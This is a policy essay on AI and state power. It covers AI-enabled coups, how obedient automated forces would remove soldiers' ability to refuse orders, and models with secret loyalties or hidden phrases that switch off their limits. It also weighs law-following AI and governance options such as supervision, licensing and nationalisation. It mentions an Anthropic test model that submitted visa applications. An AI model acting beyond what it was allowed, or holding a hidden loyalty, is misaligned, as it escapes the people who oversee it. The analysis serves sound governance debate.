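If the thesis is right about AI, models will soon let small groups do damage that only armies could do before. Controlling the leading American developers would not restore the state's monopoly for long, because the best open-weight model trails the best public one by only about three months. That lag gives a software company that learns of a flaw from a restricted model time to repair it before attackers can find it with an open-weight one, but it is far too short to replace a city's old water pumps or vaccinate a population.

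The delay is also shorter for some abilities than for others. Kimi K2.7 could already reproduce Fable 5's exploit, so controls on Fable 5 alone would not have kept the exploit from anyone willing to download Kimi K2.7.

Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery that people who hope to leave AI to a few responsible stewards ignore how strong the incentives are for others to build it. The short lag supports him. He also concludes that open models are safer, which is right only where defenders can act about as fast as attackers. Defenders may soon be able to do that for well-maintained software, but they can't for disease.

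Rules for the leading developers can still reduce the danger, since many would-be attackers will use whatever model is easiest to get. Amodei says that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, so a competitor can save money by leaving them out. A law requiring these classifiers could remove that incentive for every company it covers. The US would need an agreement with China to cover Chinese open-weight models. Amodei is sceptical about most international cooperation on AI, but he thinks biological weapons may be an exception, because dictatorships do not want a massive attack either.

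A government that took over every American lab would have better models than its private enemies, but it could not take away the models they had already downloaded. To defend itself, it mainly needs early access to the best models and people who can act on the results, and it can have both without owning the companies.

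## State control when force no longer needs many people

Arguments for putting powerful AI under the state assume that the state will remain answerable to the people it governs. Elections, courts and newspapers help keep it answerable. Even a ruler who means to ignore them needs soldiers, police officers and clerks to carry out his orders, and those people can refuse. If machines did their work, he would need to persuade far fewer people.

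### Why rulers depend on obedience

David Hume wrote that a sultan might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". Gene Sharp, an American theorist of nonviolent protest, later based a strategy on the same idea. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth explains in an interview with the Belfer Center that, in Sharp's view, no ruler holds power permanently, because all rulers rely on the cooperation of people in "pillars of support", such as the army and the civil service.

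An army strong enough to crush a revolt can also remove the ruler who pays it. In 1958 Iraq's monarchy mobilised troops to support the king of Jordan, but they marched on Baghdad and overthrew the monarchy. Chin, Song and Wright (2022), in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, therefore distinguish a force's ability to repress from its willingness. An officer ordered to fire on a crowd weighs what he will get if the ruler survives against what will happen to him if he stands aside and the ruler falls. He also has to guess what other units will do, because refusing alone is dangerous.

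### Leipzig and Berlin in 1989

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's communist government. Such protests were illegal, and tanks and soldiers with machine guns were standing by, according to DW's *The peaceful protest that brought down East Germany*. Three days earlier a local newspaper had printed a militia commander's letter making clear that his men were ready to use violence.

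Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989* reports that the city's police chief saw the size of the crowd and suggested a retreat. Erich Honecker, the country's leader, could not be reached by phone, so the acting head of the local party, on his own authority, revoked the order to break up the march. The security forces, about 8,000 strong according to *9 October in Leipzig*, withdrew at 6.35 p.m.

A month later, on 9 November, crowds gathered at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing in Berlin. Harald Jäger, the lieutenant colonel in charge of passport control, opened the barrier at 11.30 p.m., and other crossings followed. KALW (2014) says that he defied his superiors' orders, while The Local's *The guard who opened the Berlin Wall* (2014) says that he acted amid confusion and without clear orders. Jäger credits the crowd, whose will, he says, left him no alternative.

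Neither night was a simple case of men refusing an order to shoot. Berlin sent no order to attack in Leipzig, and the local officials had to decide for themselves. But they could do so only because the government had to act through them. An automated force would have followed whatever instructions someone had written for situations in which no order came.

### How often armies refuse

Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, examined 40 uprisings between 1946 and 2014 in which mostly peaceful crowds demanded a dictator's removal and the police failed to contain them. Adding up their list of cases gives these totals:

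| What the army did | Cases | Ruler gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked the protesters | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Held back or changed sides | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Seized power | 6 | 6 | 1 (one case has no data) |

Most of the rulers fell whatever the army did, but what replaced them differed more. Democracy was much more common where the army had held back or changed sides than where it had attacked or taken over. The army's choice may not have caused this difference, because generals may abandon a ruler who would have fallen anyway, and the countries where they do so may be more ready for democracy.

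The same caution applies to Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's much-quoted figure that civil resistance is 46 times more likely to change a regime if the military defects. Nepstad (2016) cites the figure in *Civil Resistance and Military Dynamics*. Protesters also cannot count on winning soldiers over by staying peaceful. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026) call the earlier evidence that peaceful protest has this effect "limited and mixed". They find that peaceful campaigns do make large-scale shifts of loyalty more likely, but only certain kinds of shift.

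Rulers try to prevent defection with methods that political scientists call coup-proofing. One method is to fill the army with people who share the ruler's tribe, sect or home region. In the 40 uprisings, armies attacked the protesters in 11 of the 17 cases where the ruler had done this, and in 8 of the other 23. Another method is to set up a rival force to watch the army. This seems to have worked less well, because armies attacked in 12 of the 28 cases with such a force and in 7 of the 12 without one.

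Saddam Hussein used both methods after the uprisings that followed the 1991 Gulf War. He created a Special Republican Guard, put his son Qusay in charge, and recruited from his home region and loyal tribes. These men expected to lose a great deal if he fell, so they had little reason to desert. Chin and colleagues looked for the same effect in every dictatorship from 1946 to 2010. Where the security forces were personally loyal to the ruler, mass uprisings and transitions to democracy were less likely, and the state responded to uprisings more violently.

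However, men chosen for personal loyalty may be poor soldiers, and the units that a ruler passes over have less to lose by turning on him. In 2011, some units of the security forces in Libya, Syria and Yemen defended the ruler while others defected.

### What automation would change

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Even dictators now need soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, which spreads power through society. AI that could replace all of them would end that dependence. They identify three dangers: systems loyal to a single leader, systems with secret loyalties that others cannot detect, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

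Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar argument about the Berlin Wall, which he says fell because the guards refused to fire. The events at Bornholmer Strasse were more complicated, but he is still right that an AI system in a guard's place would hold fire only if somebody had built it to.

Research on coup-proofing shows why this would be such a large change. A ruler who stacks his army is looking for people who will lose everything if he falls. A machine has no career or family to protect and no future under the next government, so an opposition has nothing to offer it. It can be loyal without being worse at its job, and copies of one model do not split into favoured and resentful units. Making AI more reliably obedient, which safety researchers want for other reasons, would increase the ruler's advantage.

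Punishment would also stop being a deterrent. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses Justice Sonia Sotomayor's example of a president who orders the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Even if the president were immune from prosecution, the sailors would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison for obeying. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan call AI agents that would obey such an order "AI henchmen" and point out that nobody can meaningfully punish them.

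As of December 2026, no government has an automated army. Drones can kill people, but somebody still has to maintain them, guard the prisons and control the streets. Office work is closer to automation. Boaz Barak argues on the blog Windows on Theory that current models may already be able to do much of a tax agency's work, and that whoever controlled such a workforce would have agents that "will not leak, whistleblow, or disobey an illegal order". He adds that this needs no advance in robotics, because the government already has a monopoly on violence. A ruler could therefore stop needing the cooperation of clerks long before that of soldiers.

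The argument applies to company leaders as well as to heads of state. An AI company has no troops, but if the army ran on its models, a secret loyalty to its chief executive could give him control of forces that the state believed were its own. Anthropic's inability to access Claude on the Department's networks would not prevent this, because a loyalty trained into the model would remain after deployment, just as Claude's trained refusals did. There is no public evidence that any company has done this, but the Department would need to be able to rule it out for every supplier, including those that accepted its terms.

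Company leaders also depend on people who can refuse. Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 because its engineers protested. As AI takes over more of the work of building AI, a chief executive will depend on fewer engineers, and fewer people will be able to notice a hidden change to a model. Nationalising the company would not restore this check, since the president would command the same obedient systems with the same small staff.

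### Obedient models and refusing models

Suppose the Department could choose between two models to do work that soldiers and officials do now. One obeys every lawful order, and the other refuses some lawful orders that it has learned to treat as wrong.

The obedient model removes the human check even if it never breaks the law. The Leipzig march was illegal, so a system that enforced East German law would have had grounds to clear the streets. People refuse lawful orders because the orders are cruel or because the crowd includes their neighbours, and some refusals that later generations admire were crimes at the time.

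Claude's built-in refusals preserve this kind of check, but the judgement behind them belongs to the company that trained the model. Nobody elected that company, and it may be wrong about what an officer is doing. This is the Department's best argument against the refusals, and it would apply equally to a model whose values the Department liked.

Using copies of one model to command many units makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 human commanders receive an outrageous order and each has a 30 per cent chance of refusing it. If they decide independently, about 30 will refuse, and at least ten almost certainly will. If one model commands all 100 units and treats the order the same way everywhere, there is a 70 per cent chance that none will refuse. If the order is legitimate and the chance of a mistaken refusal is 1 per cent, about one of the human commanders will refuse, while there is a 1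 per cent chance that all 100 automated units will refuse at once.

Real soldiers watch one another, so their decisions are not fully independent, and copies of a model can behave differently when they receive different information. Still, a human army usually turns against its ruler only when many soldiers have reached the same conclusion. A single training decision, made years earlier, could determine whether a whole automated force obeys an order.

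### Training models to obey the law

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose a model between these two. A "law-following" AI would do what its user wanted but refuse to break a core set of laws, including the Constitution and the criminal law. It could have legal duties without rights. Congress could refuse to fund AI agents for the government's most coercive domestic work, such as surveillance, arrests and prosecutions, until the government had shown by a specified test that the agents would obey the law.

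This addresses much of the complaint about unelected executives, because legislators and judges would set the limits in public. It also fits an "any lawful use" clause, since a model that refuses only unlawful orders still allows the Department every use the clause covers. An official who rejected even this model would have to explain why he wanted one that would obey unlawful orders.

Deciding what is unlawful is difficult. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask whether such a requirement would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and think there are good arguments that it would not. But if the model had to accept the administration's reading of the law, a president could remove the restriction with a legal memorandum. If it relied on its own reading, the developer's judgement would again influence the outcome, through the model's training. American military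 law offers a partial answer, since it presumes that an order is lawful but gives soldiers no excuse for obeying one that is plainly illegal. A model trained to that standard would refuse to murder a politician but would leave the legality of doubtful surveillance programmes to the courts.

A model might also fail to recognise a crime. In Barak's example of politically motivated tax audits, a human inspector might work out the motive from the news, but a model typically would not. It is also hard to confirm that the training has worked. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone can be sure that a model obeys the law when nobody is watching, or that no secret phrase switches off its limits.

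Even a model that followed the law perfectly would protect people only as well as the law does. It would refuse a president's order to commit a crime, but it would still enforce a law that banned peaceful protest.

### Several suppliers and human authorisation

Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent parties access to powerful AI, so that no small group has it alone. An army that bought its models from several companies would be harder for any one of them to subvert, and if one model wrongly refused an order, the refusal would not stop every unit.

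Having several suppliers would do less to restrain a head of state, who could send an order to whichever model was most willing to carry it out. The Department asked all its suppliers to accept the same terms, and at one point it sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. If every supplier met that demand, the army's models would all be similarly obedient, whichever company made them. Suppliers can check a president only if their models refuse different things and no single model can do the whole job.

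A more direct remedy is to keep people in the jobs where refusal matters most. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 already bars the army from enforcing the law at home unless Congress or the Constitution allows it, though the Insurrection Act gives presidents broad exceptions. Congress could also bar automated systems from using force against people inside the United States unless a human officer on the spot has authorised it. Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate human judgement over weapons but does not specify how many people must exercise it.

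If one officer can authorise 10,000 machines, the president needs only one loyal officer. The rule would have to limit how much force each person could authorise, and protect those who refused in good faith from dismissal. It would also have to be built into the machines' controls, since a written rule alone would not deter a president who planned to break the law.

### Rare refusals and unreliable weapons

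A defender of obedient systems can reply that soldiers rarely refuse. In Beijing in June 1989, a few soldiers reportedly fraternised with the demonstrators, but no intact unit joined them, and the army killed hundreds of people around Tiananmen Square. Refusals can also help the wrong side. When right-wing troops marched on Berlin in March 1920, the German army's leaders refused to fire on them, and the elected government fled.

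But officials in Berlin's ministries refused to work for the new rulers, workers went on strike across the country, and the putsch collapsed within days. In just over half of the uprisings that Croissant and colleagues studied (21 of 40), the army held back, changed sides or seized power. A count of refusals also misses the orders that rulers never gave because they doubted anyone would obey. Nobody knows how many there were, but the effort dictators put into coup-proofing suggests they take the risk seriously.

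The other half of the reply is that a weapon that may refuse endangers the soldiers who rely on it. This is a strong objection to a general power of refusal, and it is why Claude's unexplained refusals worried the Department. It is a much weaker objection to limits on the use of AI at home. A rule that an officer must authorise force in an American city would not slow down a system that defends a warship from missiles.

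The two settings are sometimes hard to separate. A drone bought for a foreign war can fly over Chicago, so the limit would have to apply to the machine wherever the government used it. And in a real insurrection, a rule that requires many officers to agree would delay the response and perhaps lead to more deaths. Democracies already accept some of that delay and risk when they send human troops, who may hesitate.

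## Ways of placing frontier AI under public authority

Requiring an officer to authorise force at home protects people from their government, but it doesn't limit the power of a company that the government cannot do without. Several arrangements between leaving AI companies alone and seizing them are meant to address one or both of these dangers. Four questions help to compare them: who decides how the government uses a model, who can remove that person, whether the government can act in an emergency, and what stops the company or the government from abusing its power.

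### Several suppliers on common terms

The Department has already chosen the simplest arrangement, which is to buy from several companies so that none can insist on its own terms. Officials decide how to use the models, within the law, and the president can dismiss those officials. In March, Dean Ball said on the podcast EconTalk (2026) that Claude's position as the only model on classified systems was "not a fact of physics". He was right, since eight companies had signed up by May.

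This does little to protect anyone from the government, and it only partly protects the government from its suppliers. Two models that run in the same cloud company's data centres can fail at the same time. And if one developer pulls well ahead, as Anthropic did for a while with Mythos, contracts with its competitors do not give the government the same capability.

A buyer with many suppliers also wants them to accept the same terms, and the General Services Administration (GSA) spent much of 2026 trying to write them. Under its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contracting officers were to put a new clause in every contract for AI. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the clause gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overrode any conflicting commercial terms. In the firm's hypothetical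 example, a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs would have had to certify that the developer of the underlying model complied with the clause, even though the company uses the model on standard terms it cannot negotiate.

*GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that by June a new GSA draft had pulled back from the sweeping licence and gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix a breach before the government could end a contract for cause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the version of 1 October as a "deviation", which agencies can use ahead of formal rulemaking. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that this version included changes some industry groups had asked for and was to take effect on 19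 October.

GSA published its terms, listened to objections and changed its position, which is a much better way to set terms than giving one company an ultimatum. But a later administrator can replace a deviation more easily than a full regulation, and Hegseth's January memorandum still sets policy for the Department's own AI contracts.

### Models that the government owns

The government could train a model itself, or buy the parameters of one outright with the right to retrain it. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argued for this kind of public capacity in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). A modest civilian example is Apertus, a language model that two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, publishing its parameters and details of its training data and methods. Contractors could still do some of the work on a government-owned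 model, as they have at Los Alamos, the government's nuclear weapons laboratory, which they have run since 1943.

If the Department built its own frontier model, no supplier could switch it off or withhold the next version, so few arrangements would be more dependable in an emergency. The Department would struggle to keep the model up to date, however. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The Department could afford one, but it would soon need another, and it would have to recruit researchers who can earn far more at a private lab. It could instead retrain an American open-weight model for classified work and accept being some months behind the frontier, which would matter most in cybersecurity.

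Public ownership also makes government abuse easier. The officials who give the orders could decide what the model learns to refuse, and nobody outside the government would know. Claude's refusals caused trouble, but they came from outside the chain of command. Publishing everything, as the Swiss did, would let outsiders check, but no army will do that with a model it uses in war. Congress could put the work under a separate civilian agency, as it did with the atomic bomb in 1946, and give congressional auditors access to the training.

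### Supervision on the pattern of banks

Ball thinks some public oversight of frontier developers will probably be necessary, but he does not want the government to control them. TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026) summarises his model as regulating the company rather than its products, much as the government supervises a bank without approving each loan.

The reason for regulating companies rather than models is that a legal definition of a dangerous model quickly goes out of date. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Within weeks of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which got better answers by working longer on each question, and a smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly have missed o1-mini, even though that model beat many frontier models at mathematics and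 coding. They would apply the law to any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing. Regulators could then examine everything the company does, including its security and unreleased models.

GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* explains that supervisors, unlike ordinary regulators, read internal documents, interview staff at every level, examine new products before launch and order changes when they see something worrying. A supervisor with these powers could look for a secret loyalty in a model, or learn that a company was withholding a model far stronger than any it sold. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a lighter system, in which the government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that volunteer, and would protect those developers from lawsuits over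 what their customers do.

The supervision Ball describes would not have settled the dispute over Claude. An AI supervisor would not tell Anthropic what to sell to the Pentagon, just as a bank examiner does not tell a bank whom to lend to. Supervision addresses what a developer might do in secret, but Anthropic had written its two restrictions into a contract.

Bank law also has an emergency power that would suit AI. When Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday in March 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation took it over and reopened its branches the following Monday. If an AI developer collapsed, a similar law could let the government keep its model running for the soldiers and hospitals that relied on it, without taking permanent ownership of the company.

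Silicon Valley Bank is also the best argument against supervising AI companies the way banks are supervised. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo 2026) begins with the three banks that regulators closed in spring 2023, the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in American history. Supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank's problems but did not force it to fix them in time. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. AI supervisors would know less about their subject than bank examiners do, and the companies would change faster.

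Supervisors can abuse their discretion or fail to use it. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* accepts that they hold real power, at times with limited accountability, but finds that they often use it effectively. Courts offer some protection against abuse. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association sue a New York financial regulator for allegedly pressing insurers to drop the group because of its views. An AI supervisor who pressured a developer's customers in order to punish the developer for its politics could face the same kind of claim.

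### The accord, the task force and the assessors

Parts of a supervisory system appeared in the autumn of 2026, almost all of them voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The accord has four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

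Five days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026).

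Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, so it has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. It has ordered a report on AI's risks from the president's science advisers and warned companies to report incidents to the government promptly. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

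Michael is to build the system through which companies report breaches and jailbreaks. He knows the subject, but he also wrote the memorandum that called Anthropic a supply chain risk. Kupor's office blocked Claude on the day of the break. Anthropic would have to report its failures to an official whose department is fighting the company in court and buys from its competitors. Congress would do better to send the reports to an agency that neither buys AI nor has a case against a supplier.

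Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects the companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation with the task force's approval. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he compares it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which Clayton oversaw as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. A few firms cannot easily capture that authority, because it has thousands of members and its board includes public-interest directors. Six AI companies writing their own standards would lack those protections. Nguyen would add hospitals, banks, government laboratories and public-interest groups, which could complain publicly or to a government overseer if the companies ignored them.

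The outside assessors come closest to bank examiners. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

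The assessors can tell the public things it would otherwise never learn, but they cannot order a company to change anything. No federal law requires either company to keep them, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

### Licensing dangerous capabilities

Noah Smith asks in Noahpinion why the law treats AI agents differently from weapons. Americans may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun, whereas anyone can use an agent without a licence. He notes that governments regulated drones almost from the start, probably because people found them a nuisance and worried about privacy. He suggests, half-jokingly, that people might take AI rules more seriously if they heard that agents could hack their home cameras, but he does not offer a detailed scheme.

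A licensing law might exempt ordinary models and cover only particular abilities, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or designing viruses. Anthropic, a private company, already decides which organisations may use the less restricted Mythos models, so a hospital it turns down has no agency or court to appeal to. Under such a law, a public agency would make that decision using published criteria and give reasons. In an emergency, the agency could suspend a licence, much as the government shut down Fable 5 in June.

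The agency would first have to decide which abilities are dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that experts still disagree about how to measure dangerous properties, and that these are likely to emerge during training, before anyone applies for a licence to sell the model. Foreign open-weight models would remain outside the licensing system.

Licensing would also do little to restrain the government's own conduct. American weapons laws generally exempt the armed forces and the police, and an AI law with the same exemptions would let the Department use any model as it liked. Licensing could even make matters worse, because an administration could withhold a licence from a developer that had refused its terms. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring the agency to license anyone who meets the published conditions and by giving applicants a quick appeal to a court.

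### Part ownership and nationalisation

A government can control some of a company's decisions without running it. In June 2025 the US government took a "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy it. The share lets the government veto steps such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants early. Two months later the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government block a sale to foreign owners, or stop the company from withdrawing a model that troops were using, while the company kept paying for its own data centres.

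The veto attached to the US Steel share belongs to Trump or someone he names while he is president, and then passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. A similar veto over an AI company would give one person a great deal of power. A government that owns part of one developer also has a reason to favour it over the others, which would undermine the policy of buying from several.

Full nationalisation, which Ackerman recommends and Karp fears, would end the companies' power over the government. Officials could give orders directly, in an emergency or at any other time. Ball objects that a government that owned superintelligence would almost certainly become a tyranny, because people would use the technology in every part of their lives. According to TBPN Digest, he grants that state control worked for nuclear weapons but says it held back nuclear energy. That example is weaker than it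 looks, since Congress let private companies own reactors after only eight years. He made a better argument on EconTalk, where he said that foreign buyers are wary of Chinese technology companies because they see those companies as assets of the Chinese military, and American companies would lose an advantage if buyers came to see them the same way.

Ball also said that he worries less about private power because companies "don't have the monopoly on legitimate violence". Smith would answer that this is not reassuring if a company's AI could defeat the army. Both could be right at different times, but if Washington nationalised a lab too early, it would be hard to return the lab to private ownership.

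Ball thinks the government can prepare for emergencies without owning anything. Under the AI Action Plan, which he helped write, the Department is to arrange in advance for priority use of cloud companies' computers in a national emergency. This would give the government computers but no model to run on them, so it would still need its own copies of models or an order compelling developers to supply them.

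### Competition, norms and narrow rules

Dwarkesh Patel would create the fewest new institutions. He relies on competition between developers to stop any one of them from ruling the rest, on political norms to stop governments from using AI to control their citizens, and on narrow rules against destructive uses. Such a rule might make it a crime to use a model to design a pathogen, without creating an agency to oversee everyone who builds models.

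The strength of this approach is that it gives officials few powers to misuse. A regulator with broad authority over "national security risks" could have called Anthropic's two restrictions such a risk and forced the company to drop them, perhaps legally, whereas a prosecutor who could act only against people making pathogens would have had no power to do so.

Competition, though, restrains companies much more than the state. When Anthropic refused the Department's terms, OpenAI announced a deal within hours. That leaves norms to restrain the government. Norms sometimes hold, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the norm against treating an American company as a foreign saboteur held only until someone in office wanted to break it. By Patel's own estimate, watching every camera in the country will soon be cheap, so a norm against doing so will have to hold even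 when cost is no longer a deterrent.

Narrow rules also work mainly after harm is done. Prosecuting someone for releasing a virus would do little for the people who had already caught it, so supporters of licensing want to act earlier.

### Which danger each arrangement addresses

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can remove them | In an emergency | What limits abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Officials, within the law and their contracts | The president | Switch to another model | Competitors limit a company, but little limits officials |
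| Government-owned model | Officials | The president | Run its own copy | Congress's audits and control of money |
| Bank-style supervision | Supervisors on safety, buyer and seller on use | The president, unless Congress protects them | Order changes, or take over a failing developer if the law allows | Inspection of companies, and courts' review of supervisors |
| Licensing | A licensing agency | The president, unless Congress protects them | Suspend a licence | Published conditions and appeals |
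| Golden share | The company, subject to a government veto | Shareholders for the company, voters for the president | Block a withdrawal | Limits written into the share |
| Nationalisation | Officials | The president | Give direct orders | Congress and the courts |
| Competition and narrow rules | Buyers and sellers, with legislators defining crimes | Shareholders, the president and voters, each for their own side | Use existing emergency powers | Competitors, courts and public opinion |

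Licensing, golden shares, nationalisation, government-owned models and the use of several suppliers all reduce companies' power, but do little or nothing to stop a government from misusing AI. Patel's approach is meant to address both dangers, but it is weak against the government. Supervision also partly addresses both, because it exposes what companies do in secret and replaces threats from angry officials with powers that a court can review. As Ball describes it, though, supervision would protect companies from the government without giving citizens any more protection.

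None of the seven approaches addresses only government abuse. Laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons do, and Anthropic tried to with its two restrictions. Supervision could do much more to address government abuse if the supervisors also inspected the models the government uses, tested them for loyalty to any one person, and reported their findings to Congress.

Such supervisors would need protection from the president, which is hard to provide. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although a 1914 law allowed removal only for specified causes such as neglect of duty. Officials whom the president cannot easily dismiss are also less accountable to voters. Luckey's complaint about unelected executives would apply to unelected supervisors too, though Congress could at least change their powers.

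The new Congress meets less than six weeks before the task force's deadline. Trump could veto any statute, and Mascellino notes that the president has resisted calls for new safety rules. But the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. The companies have already accepted outside audits, so a bill that made the audits compulsory and sent the results to an independent agency would require little more of them than they have promised. Committees also don't need the president's approval to summon the assessors, subpoena the incident reports that Michael collects, and ask the Department what it now does with the models it bought for every lawful use.
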